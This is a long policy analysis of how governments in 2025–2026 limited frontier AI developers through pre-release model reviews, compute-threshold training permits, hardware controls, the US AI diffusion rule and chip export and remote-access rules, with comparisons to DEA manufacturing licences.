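A developer can refuse a voluntary review, but refusing may cost more than complying. Suppose the delay costs the company $c$, the chance that the government punishes a refusal is $p$, and the punishment would cost $L$. A company that cares only about money complies when

$$c < pL$$

The June letter gave every developer reason to raise its estimates of both $p$ and $L$. OpenAI agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's public model was still switched off, and the Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note. The timing is consistent with this, but there is no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives. It may have shared the concerns of the government, its customer, or wanted to maintain good relations with it.

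Companies have incentives to take part, as well as threats if they don't. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy observes that a company can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government, because the benchmark is classified. Participants also help choose which partners get early access, which is a commercial advantage. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that participants may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Reddy thinks labs are unlikely to make the framework irrelevant by declining to take part, after what happened to Anthropic.

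The arrangement gives developers less protection than a licence, which remains valid as long as they follow its conditions. Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the government for weeks but still lost the model three days after launch. Londoño (2026) makes a similar argument in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but considers it better than the current arrangement, because the FDA has an established procedure and must give technical reasons tied to specific risks. Anthropic had to negotiate in private over evidence the public had not seen. Londoño expects such a system to invite retaliation and favouritism.

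The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches much the same view. It worries that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a clear and fair process.

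Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, objects to approving models one at a time. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes that independent organisations audit the labs. One reader with long government experience replied that somebody in government still has to decide who gets capabilities that affect national security. Ball's audits would not settle that question. The Accord's external auditors are a small step toward Ball's proposal.

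Section 3(c) is the administration's formal answer to the charge of licensing. The Center for American Progress calls the June controls a "stark contradiction" of that clause. This describes the policy fairly, but it is a weaker legal argument because of the powers that Section 5 preserves. The order also sensibly justifies early access as a way to help hospitals, banks and utilities repair their software before attackers can use the same model. Keeping the test questions secret probably helps too, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. But the government could publish its deadlines, its grounds for objecting and a way to appeal without giving attackers anything useful.

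### Effect on the number of developers

No company is known to have left the frontier because of these measures. Artificial Analysis's count of frontier labs rose from two to six in the same weeks as the Anthropic suspension and the GPT-5.6 delay, and at least two of the added labs were American. Those labs had probably begun training before June, so the increase is weak evidence that approval does no harm, but it does rule out any large immediate reduction in the number of frontier labs.

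One would expect a small effect, because labs can keep training models while the government controls their release. The June letter was a partial exception, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the new models even for research. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule, if it lasted, would make it very hard for American labs to attract the foreign researchers they depend on. If the rule had stayed in force for a year, Anthropic might well have lost its place among the leading labs.

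A review that delayed all American labs equally would not change their order among themselves, but it would shrink their lead over foreign labs. A 30-day review of every model would use up about a third of Anthropic's three-month lead over Moonshot, which needs no American approval. If Anthropic kept training during the reviews, it would lose those 30 days only once, not with each model.

Developers may not all wait equally long, or be equally able to wait. Anthropic was able to rely on its older models for nearly three weeks, but a start-up with a single product could not have done so. A small company would also struggle to match the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government. However, the benchmark measures hacking ability, so a start-up could grow for some time before its models qualified for review.

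The main evidence for political bias is the treatment of Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls, which makes a purely technical motive harder to believe. But Anthropic topped Artificial Analysis's ranking in mid-July and signed the Accord in September. If officials meant to force it out of frontier AI development, they failed, although a poorer company might not have survived the same treatment.

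Better evidence would come from a public record of when each developer submitted a model, when the government cleared it and on what conditions. If small or disfavoured companies waited longer than others for models with similar test scores, that would suggest an unequal burden. It would also suggest one if investors withdrew from a new lab and cited the risk of a suspension, or if American founders launched abroad to avoid review. Some effects would be harder to detect, such as a company deliberately keeping its models too weak at hacking to qualify for review. Even if a developer exited after a long delay, the delay might not be the cause, since Google lost and regained its rank this autumn with no known government delay to explain either change.

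## Permits for training runs above a compute threshold

In 2026 American officials stepped in only after Anthropic and OpenAI had trained their models. Under a permit system, officials would decide before training starts. A developer planning a run above a compute threshold, an amount of training compute written into the rule, would describe the run and wait for approval. Unlike a licence, a permit covers a single run, so a lab that trains three large models would need three permits.

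### Why regulators count operations

Officials can know roughly how much compute a model will take before it is trained, because the developer can estimate the total from the number of chips and days it has booked. But nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose limiting compute, although they would prefer to limit capability, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that capability tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

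Officials can also check a developer's figure against its hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML of the Netherlands alone builds the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that knows where the chips went can work out the maximum amount of computation any company could have done. Governments have made little use of this method so far. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves.

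### Reporting, permission and prohibition

The best-known threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model that took only 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

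In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order. Biden's 2025 diffusion rule used the same threshold for export controls. Reporting rules probably have little effect on the number of developers, because any developer that reports can go ahead with training.

Most proposals for permits or bans come from people who want to prevent superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. The four that name thresholds are the two 2025 papers above, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

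| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lighter control above | Hardware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (written approval) | Clusters above 16 H100s only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | Remote permission above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban on running a model above 10²⁰ |

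Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but Al Ramiah and colleagues give it only as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten also class Aguirre's lower threshold as licensing, but in Aguirre's worked example, companies only have to enter the run in a government database. Aguirre would require approval before training for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, regardless of its compute.

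The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues goes further than "monitoring", the word Koopmanschap and Barten use for it. A developer planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must disclose all its training code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, so either country's inspectors could block a run by the other country's companies.

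The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, so their effects would be very different. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. A ban at that level would stop all twelve organisations on Epoch AI's list from training at the scale that put them there. They could still sell their existing models, but no company could train at today's frontier. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would set the limit at about twice the compute used for the largest run on that list, xAI's Grok-3. The number of frontier developers might then rise as others caught up, as it might under ControlAI's ceiling on capability.

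### Chips that need renewed permission

A permit system also needs a way to stop companies that train without a permit. Aguirre proposes building this control into the hardware. Chips in any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", a system that receives data on their activity and requests for more computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues include a variant called offline licensing, in which a chip's built-in software requires a new digital licence after a limited amount of use. Officials could refuse a run, or halt one halfway through, by not renewing the licence.

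The speed limit makes uncontrolled hardware too slow to be useful. A cluster just under 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 500 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed, would need 116 days at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations and almost 32 years to perform 10²⁷.

Chips with secure controls of this kind are not yet available. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop, and would rely on inspectors until then. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run on them would take about a week to reach the amount of compute that requires approval under the treaty, and two years to reach the amount that is banned.

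Koopmanschap and Barten consider known and newly made chips fairly easy to control. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A container with 100 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Inspectors would therefore have to find containers to enforce the treaty's ban, but with a threshold of 10²⁶ they could concentrate on buildings that satellites can usually spot. They could still miss large buildings if the owners disguise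 them, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with up to 100,000 chips.

Hidden chips are mainly a problem for treaties between rival states. A national permit system could probably control domestic commercial labs without finding every chip, because a company that wants customers and investors has to show them its model.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

The same assumed chip speed gives a rough price for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

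$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times3600}\approx 6.9\times10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 69 million chip-hours cost about $140 million. A hundred thousand chips would finish the run in 29 days. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that large runs achieve between 20% and 60% of their chips' peak speed. The run would cost about $280 million at 20% and $94 million at 60%. None of these figures includes staff, data, experiments or failed runs, so becoming a frontier developer costs a good deal more.

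The price of a given capability also falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is another assumption, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need this much after $t$ years:

$$C(t)=\frac{10^{26}}{3^{t}}$$

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for this capability threefold a year, the requirement drops from 10²⁶ to below 10²⁵ FLOP after $\ln 10/\ln 3\approx 2.1$ years, when the run would cost about $14 million at today's prices. Epoch AI reports estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, at which the drop would take 3.9 years or 1.4 years, respectively. At the threefold rate, a permit rule at 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering this capability almost at once, and a rule at 10²⁵ would do so in early 2029.

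The company that trained this cheaper model would not be a frontier developer, because the leaders would by then be doing much larger training runs. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 24-fold over the same 2.1 years.

Limits on compute probably would not stop algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past innovations had required and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, which is much harder to measure than chips.

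### How many models would need a permit

Epoch AI and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) both forecast how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch first projects the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that run much as it has been since 2010, and samples a projected number of models from that distribution. In its scenarios for 2030, the largest cluster is worth between $30 billion and $1 trillion.

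Kumar and Manning start with the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023, when models at least a tenth the size of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

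| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of | Epoch AI, median (low and high scenarios) | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | About 30 (10–80) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | – | 81 (45–148) |
| 2029 | 235 (61–528) | – |

The forecasts are close for 2026 and then diverge, probably in part because Kumar and Manning expect a growing share of compute to go to uses other than training.

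It is difficult to tell which forecast is doing better. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP looked reasonable, because their interval for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64 models and Epoch's mid-2025 list already had 33, with another 22 that might qualify. That list had two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and there has been no reliable count since. A government with a reporting rule would know how many permits it would soon have to issue.

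Both forecasts are for the number of models, not developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch's list. The totals are also cumulative, so a model remains in the count after its developer has left the frontier. The list has nearly three models per organisation. At that ratio, the 24 models that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about nine developers, but the figure could easily be lower if the leading labs release models more often than they used to.

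In Kumar and Manning's model, the one indication of how many developers there might be is the share of a year's training compute that the largest run uses. They use a range from 5% to 50%. At most two companies can train at that scale if the share is 50%, and at most twenty if it is 5%. Their forecast is therefore compatible with almost any number of frontier developers that people seriously discuss.

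There could also be more permits than models, because labs would need one for every large run, including those whose results they never release. A single country could issue fewer permits than there are models, because foreign labs would not apply there.

### Ways around the threshold

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could reach frontier capability while staying under a compute threshold. The developer could adapt a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more computation for each answer.

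Some of these gaps depend on how a rule defines training. Developers now do extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A rule that counted only a model's initial training would leave this out. Scher and colleagues count as training any process that adjusts a model's parameters, and set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty.

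Computation spent on answers, known as inference, is harder to regulate. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the existing threshold rules imposes duties based on it. Aguirre proposes capping it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly 50,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed. OpenAI had about 35 times that capacity at the end of 2025, much of it presumably serving separate users. If regulators added up the computation for all those users, the cap would penalize a company for having many of them. Counting each conversation separately would let a company avoid the cap by dividing one large task among thousands of copies of a model.

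A developer could also divide a training run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Scher and colleagues would treat chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, even in different buildings. They would also limit the memory of uncontrolled clusters, which makes it harder to train a large model on many small ones. But the lower the limit, the more ordinary hardware it affects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so to enforce a limit in the tens of chips, officials would have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming cards.

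A developer can train a capable model with little compute by distilling a stronger model's answers. Aguirre would close this gap by adding the stronger model's training compute to the new model's total, and would do the same when someone fine-tunes an existing model. But anyone who adapted Moonshot's Kimi would then have to count all the compute Moonshot used to train it, and a small business might have to register a project that cost it $10,000. A company that distilled a closed model might not know what total to report.

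Scher and colleagues' separate limit for further training seems more practical for adapted models, because it counts only the compute that the new developer adds. At the speed and price assumed above, reaching the limit of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000. The limit doesn't address distillation into a wholly new model, which would count as a separate, small training run.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

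*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that governments be able to change both the value of a threshold and what it measures. The European Commission can already revise the value of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold without a full parliamentary vote, though the AI Act gives no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶.

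Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If officials want to control a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revising it when a new model matches an earlier test result with less compute. If officials want to regulate only the leading developers, the threshold has to rise with the largest run. Kumar and Manning examine one such rule, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far.

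The table starts from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and an assumed largest run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It uses the assumptions above that each year algorithms improve threefold and the largest run grows 4.6-fold.

| Rule | Threshold after two years | Cost of a run at the threshold, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as algorithms improve | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $15 million |
| Stays fixed | 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million |
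| Rises with the largest run | 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.9 billion |

Under a fixed threshold, more companies would need permits over time. Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply about 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and 34 in 2028. Waiting times could lengthen considerably if the permit office did not grow. Many applicants would be well behind the frontier, and lowering the threshold would add still more of them, including firms that could never afford to compete with OpenAI.

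A rising threshold keeps the permitting work manageable. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year above such a threshold, although the 90% interval runs from 6 to 35. But a rising threshold also lets more companies train powerful models without a permit. After two years, a company could use 21 times as much compute as today's threshold allows without needing one. Because of better algorithms, the resulting model would be as capable as one trained with today's methods on about 190 times the threshold. If a model trained with just over 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous enough to need a permit now, it is hard to see why a much more capable model should not need one in 2028.

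The point at which a newcomer must first apply for a permit matters most for the number of frontier developers. Under a fixed threshold, a start-up would first apply when its runs cost $140 million, and would have some experience of the process by the time it reached the frontier. Under a rising threshold, it could grow for longer without needing a permit, but any refusal would come when it was ready to spend billions on a single run.

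A rising threshold also gives the largest developer some influence over other developers' obligations. If one lab trained a model with more than ten times the compute of any other, its rivals could repeat their own largest runs without a permit. Only the leader would have to wait for approval, which would help the others catch up.

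## The 2025 US AI diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, on where companies could assemble enough chips to train a frontier model. The rule did not limit the number of developers. An American or French start-up could have entered the field much as before, but an Indian one would have faced limits on its chips and a further hurdle before any very large training run. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to start complying.

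### Three groups of countries

The United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added other countries in 2023. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the requirement to the whole world. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Exceptions to it divided countries into three groups.

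The rule let a company buy chips without a licence if its headquarters and data centre were in the United States or any of 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Officials would normally refuse applications from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, as they already did. A Chinese company could not avoid this by putting its data centre in Brazil. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), could buy chips up to fixed ceilings. They included India, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

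Of the twelve organisations on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, eight were in the favoured group (seven American companies and France's Mistral) and three are Chinese. Only Saudi Aramco was in the middle group, where the new ceilings applied.

### Limits on chips

The bureau measured exports in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The table converts the middle group's ceilings into H100s and shows how long that many chips would take to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming, as before, that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

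| Ceiling | TPP | H100s | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Trusted operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 11 days |
| Same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

Ordinary licence holders in a country shared its allocation. The United States could double the allocation for a government that gave adequate security assurances. Small orders and trusted operators' chips did not count towards it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

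The rule had two kinds of trusted operators, which it called validated end users. A company from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for "national" status, one host country at a time. It had to meet detailed security standards and use no advanced Chinese chips, and the host government needed an arrangement with Washington. Several national operators could work in one country, each with its own ceiling. The bureau set these ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

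Companies from the favoured group could instead apply for "universal" status, which covered data centres almost anywhere. The regulation, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies with this status place at most 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the US. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put 250,000 in the middle group, spread over at least four countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, such as India.

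### Control of model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's headquarters were outside the favoured group. American and allied companies could store weights in middle-group countries under strict security, and customers there could still use the models over the internet. These companies could let their permanent foreign employees work with the weights, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not allow.

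Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. The second exemption would have mattered more than the bureau expected. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. By December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the leading closed models. If the rule had survived, it would have controlled only closed models better than Kimi, and Moonshot could have ended the controls on an American model by publishing a stronger one.

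### What a lab would have needed

To train a frontier model in France, Mistral would have needed little more than a certificate promising not to pass its chips to companies based outside the favoured group, or to rent them to such companies for training controlled models. The seller would have had to file the certificate with the bureau only if the order brought Mistral's total to about 16,000 H100s. Building in Poland would have been harder, because Mistral would have needed either a licence, which officials would normally grant, or universal status, which came with a 7% ceiling.

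Small orders would not have given an Indian start-up nearly enough chips. With a licence, it could in principle have bought India's whole allocation and finished a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two months, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 months. That purchase would have stopped ordinary licences for other Indian buyers until at least 2028, unless the US government raised the allocation.

National status allowed a company many more chips but banned it from training controlled models outside the favoured group without separate permission. The start-up could have had 270,000 H100s at the end of 2026 and still been unable to train a closed model at the frontier. It could have trained a closed model about as capable as Kimi, because of the exemption tied to open-weight models. That might well have qualified it as a frontier developer under a definition that allowed a three-month lag.

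Renting chips would not have solved the start-up's problem, because trusted operators could not rent them to an Indian company for a controlled training run either. But the start-up could have moved its headquarters to London, because the restrictions depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were based, not on the founders' nationality. The rule might therefore have changed the location of new developers more than their number.

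Moonshot could not have expected a licence to buy advanced data-centre chips anywhere in the world. It could still have rented them abroad to train models below 10²⁶ FLOP or to answer users' requests.

### Reasons and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models above 10²⁶ FLOP would make it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Chips and weights sent abroad, even to an ally, could reach adversaries, and Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Slowing the spread of the largest clusters would also give officials time to understand each generation of models. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saying that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United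 States and closely allied countries". Few AI policies are so open about aiming to limit where frontier developers can work.

Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American leadership by driving customers to other suppliers. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, warned that the rule would send business to Chinese competitors. The administration answered that small orders needed no licence and that customers who accepted the security conditions could buy far more.

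Oracle's warning also assumes that Chinese chipmakers had enough chips to sell, which they probably did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes Moonshot as still relying on overseas computing power in November 2026, which it would have less reason to do if good Chinese chips were plentiful. The warning is stronger over the longer term, because a fixed ceiling gives the countries under it a reason to help pay for an alternative to Nvidia.

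The European Commission objected to the division of the EU's single market and argued that selling chips to any member state was in America's interest. Poland, one of the excluded members, also complained. The bureau said it favoured countries that had measures to stop chips from being diverted and economies that would use AI to advance shared interests. It did not explain its decision for each country, so Poland could not easily tell what it would have to change. A country could double its allocation by giving assurances to Washington, but Poland would still have had a ceiling, unlike Germany.

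This seems to me the weakest part of the administration's case.

### Withdrawal in May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The new administration argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The bureau also promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

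As a result, nobody observed the effects either side had predicted. No national operator trained models under the ceilings, and no customer turned to Huawei because of them. The rule shows one way a government might restrict where frontier developers operate, but it provides no evidence of whether this works.

In September 2026, sixteen months after the rule's withdrawal, the seven top-ranked labs were all American or Chinese, and Mistral, the strongest from anywhere else, was in the favoured group. Even without the ceilings, no lab from the middle group had reached the frontier, presumably because frontier development is expensive and experienced researchers are hard to hire. The rule would therefore probably have excluded few developers, if any, by the end of 2026. But sixteen months is a short time to build a frontier lab, and the ceilings might have kept out more companies later.

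### Later controls on chips and remote access

The Trump administration at first put more emphasis on selling American technology. In July 2025 the president issued an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, for a programme to promote exports of complete AI systems, from chips to models. In *Promoting the Stack*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that the programme could become a lighter version of Biden's universal status.

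The bureau also loosened controls on China in one respect. From 15 January 2026, it would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, limits the exports' total processing performance to half of what goes to customers in the United States. Unlike the diffusion rule's ceilings, this limit rises automatically as American purchases grow. Applicants must also list any remote users based in China and seven other places.

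Chips for Chinese companies' data centres abroad remained under export control. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. As Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains, that requirement dates from 2023 and did not depend on the diffusion rule.

But a Chinese lab could use chips without owning them, for example by renting them from a Malaysian company and sending its work there over the internet. The House's January bill on remote access was meant to close this gap. It passed by 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The administration then prepared its own measure, which Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in its headline.

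That measure took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times reports that it imposes licensing requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The diffusion rule would have restricted rentals only when they were used to train controlled models, so the new rule is stricter towards Chinese labs on this point. But it does not bring back the national ceilings, so an Indian start-up has more freedom than it would have had under Biden's rule.

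Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These anonymous sources were describing the worst case, only a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot may keep some access if officials grant licences, and it may be able to obtain H200s under the January policy.

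A longer interval between major releases could still make a large difference to whether Moonshot counts as a frontier developer. Suppose each of its major models is three months behind the leaders at release, and the leaders keep improving. The gap would grow to nine months before the next release if Moonshot released a major model every six months, and to fifteen if it did so once a year. If a frontier developer may be at most six months behind, Moonshot would qualify half the time on its usual six-month schedule and a quarter of the time on the yearly one. Smaller updates between major releases would reduce the difference.

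The evidence from Z.ai is more difficult to interpret because American labs were also making their models harder to distil. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on the labs' safeguards and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. It has 750 billion parameters, but Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. If so, efficiency gains could offset part of the loss of chips.

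Other developers may also benefit from the chips that Chinese labs can no longer rent. By late November, Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. The new rule may not be the only reason, but if prices stay lower, start-ups elsewhere would be able to train large models more cheaply.

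## Licences limited to a set number: controlled substances and radio spectrum

None of the policies described so far fixes how many companies may train frontier models, but governments have considered or set such limits in other industries. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to consider limiting the number of companies that make the most tightly controlled drugs in bulk. In 2000, Britain auctioned exactly five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks.

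### How the DEA decides the number

The act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedules I and II, which include heroin and morphine, have the strictest rules. Before a company can make one of these drugs in bulk, or import the raw materials for it, the DEA must find that registering the company is in the public interest. The agency weighs six factors, including the company's criminal record, experience and compliance with state law.

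The first factor, in 21 U.S.C. 823(a)(1), concerns diversion, the leakage of legal drugs into illegal use. The DEA is to control diversion by limiting production to "a number of establishments which can produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions". The same wording appears in the federal rules for marijuana growers, eCFR's *Application of the public interest factors*. Judge Howard (2013), in *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, notes that a 1960 law had called for the smallest number of manufacturers that could supply the country. In 1970 Congress dropped "smallest" and added the competition condition. It left out the limit for the less dangerous drugs in schedules III to V.

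The clause sets no number, and the DEA doesn't announce one. It considers applications one at a time, and existing manufacturers have 60 days to object. Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the agency need not limit the number of manufacturers just because fewer could supply the market. In the mid-1990s the DEA said it had never refused an applicant solely because adding a manufacturer would increase the danger of diversion or harm competition.

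Production quotas limit the quantity of each drug separately. Every year the DEA sets a total, $Q$, for each schedule I or II drug, and each manufacturer applies for its own share, $q_i$. With $n$ manufacturers,

$$q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n\le Q$$

Adding a manufacturer therefore doesn't have to increase production of the drug. The agency can also change a drug's total quota at any time, according to eCFR's *Adjustments of aggregate production quotas*, whereas adding a manufacturer can take years.

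Quotas require officials to predict demand, and many patients think officials do it badly. DEA received 5,044 comments on its proposed production quotas for 2026 (*Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances*, 2026). Patients described visiting several pharmacies to fill a prescription, and palliative care groups cited shortages of injectable fentanyl and morphine. The agency replied that injectables use less than 5% of the relevant quotas and that manufacturing and supply problems can also cause shortages.

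### How courts have read the clause

In the late 1990s, only two companies, Noramco and Mallinckrodt, could import the opium and poppy straw used to make morphine and oxycodone. Johnson Matthey, which made oxycodone, had to buy its raw material from these two rivals. It applied to import its own, and two other companies later applied as well. Existing importers opposed all three applications.

| Applicant | Applied | DEA approved | Court rejected rivals' challenge |
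|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson Matthey | December 1998 | May 2002 (with conditions) | July 2004 |
| Penick | April 2000 | February 2003 | July 2004 |
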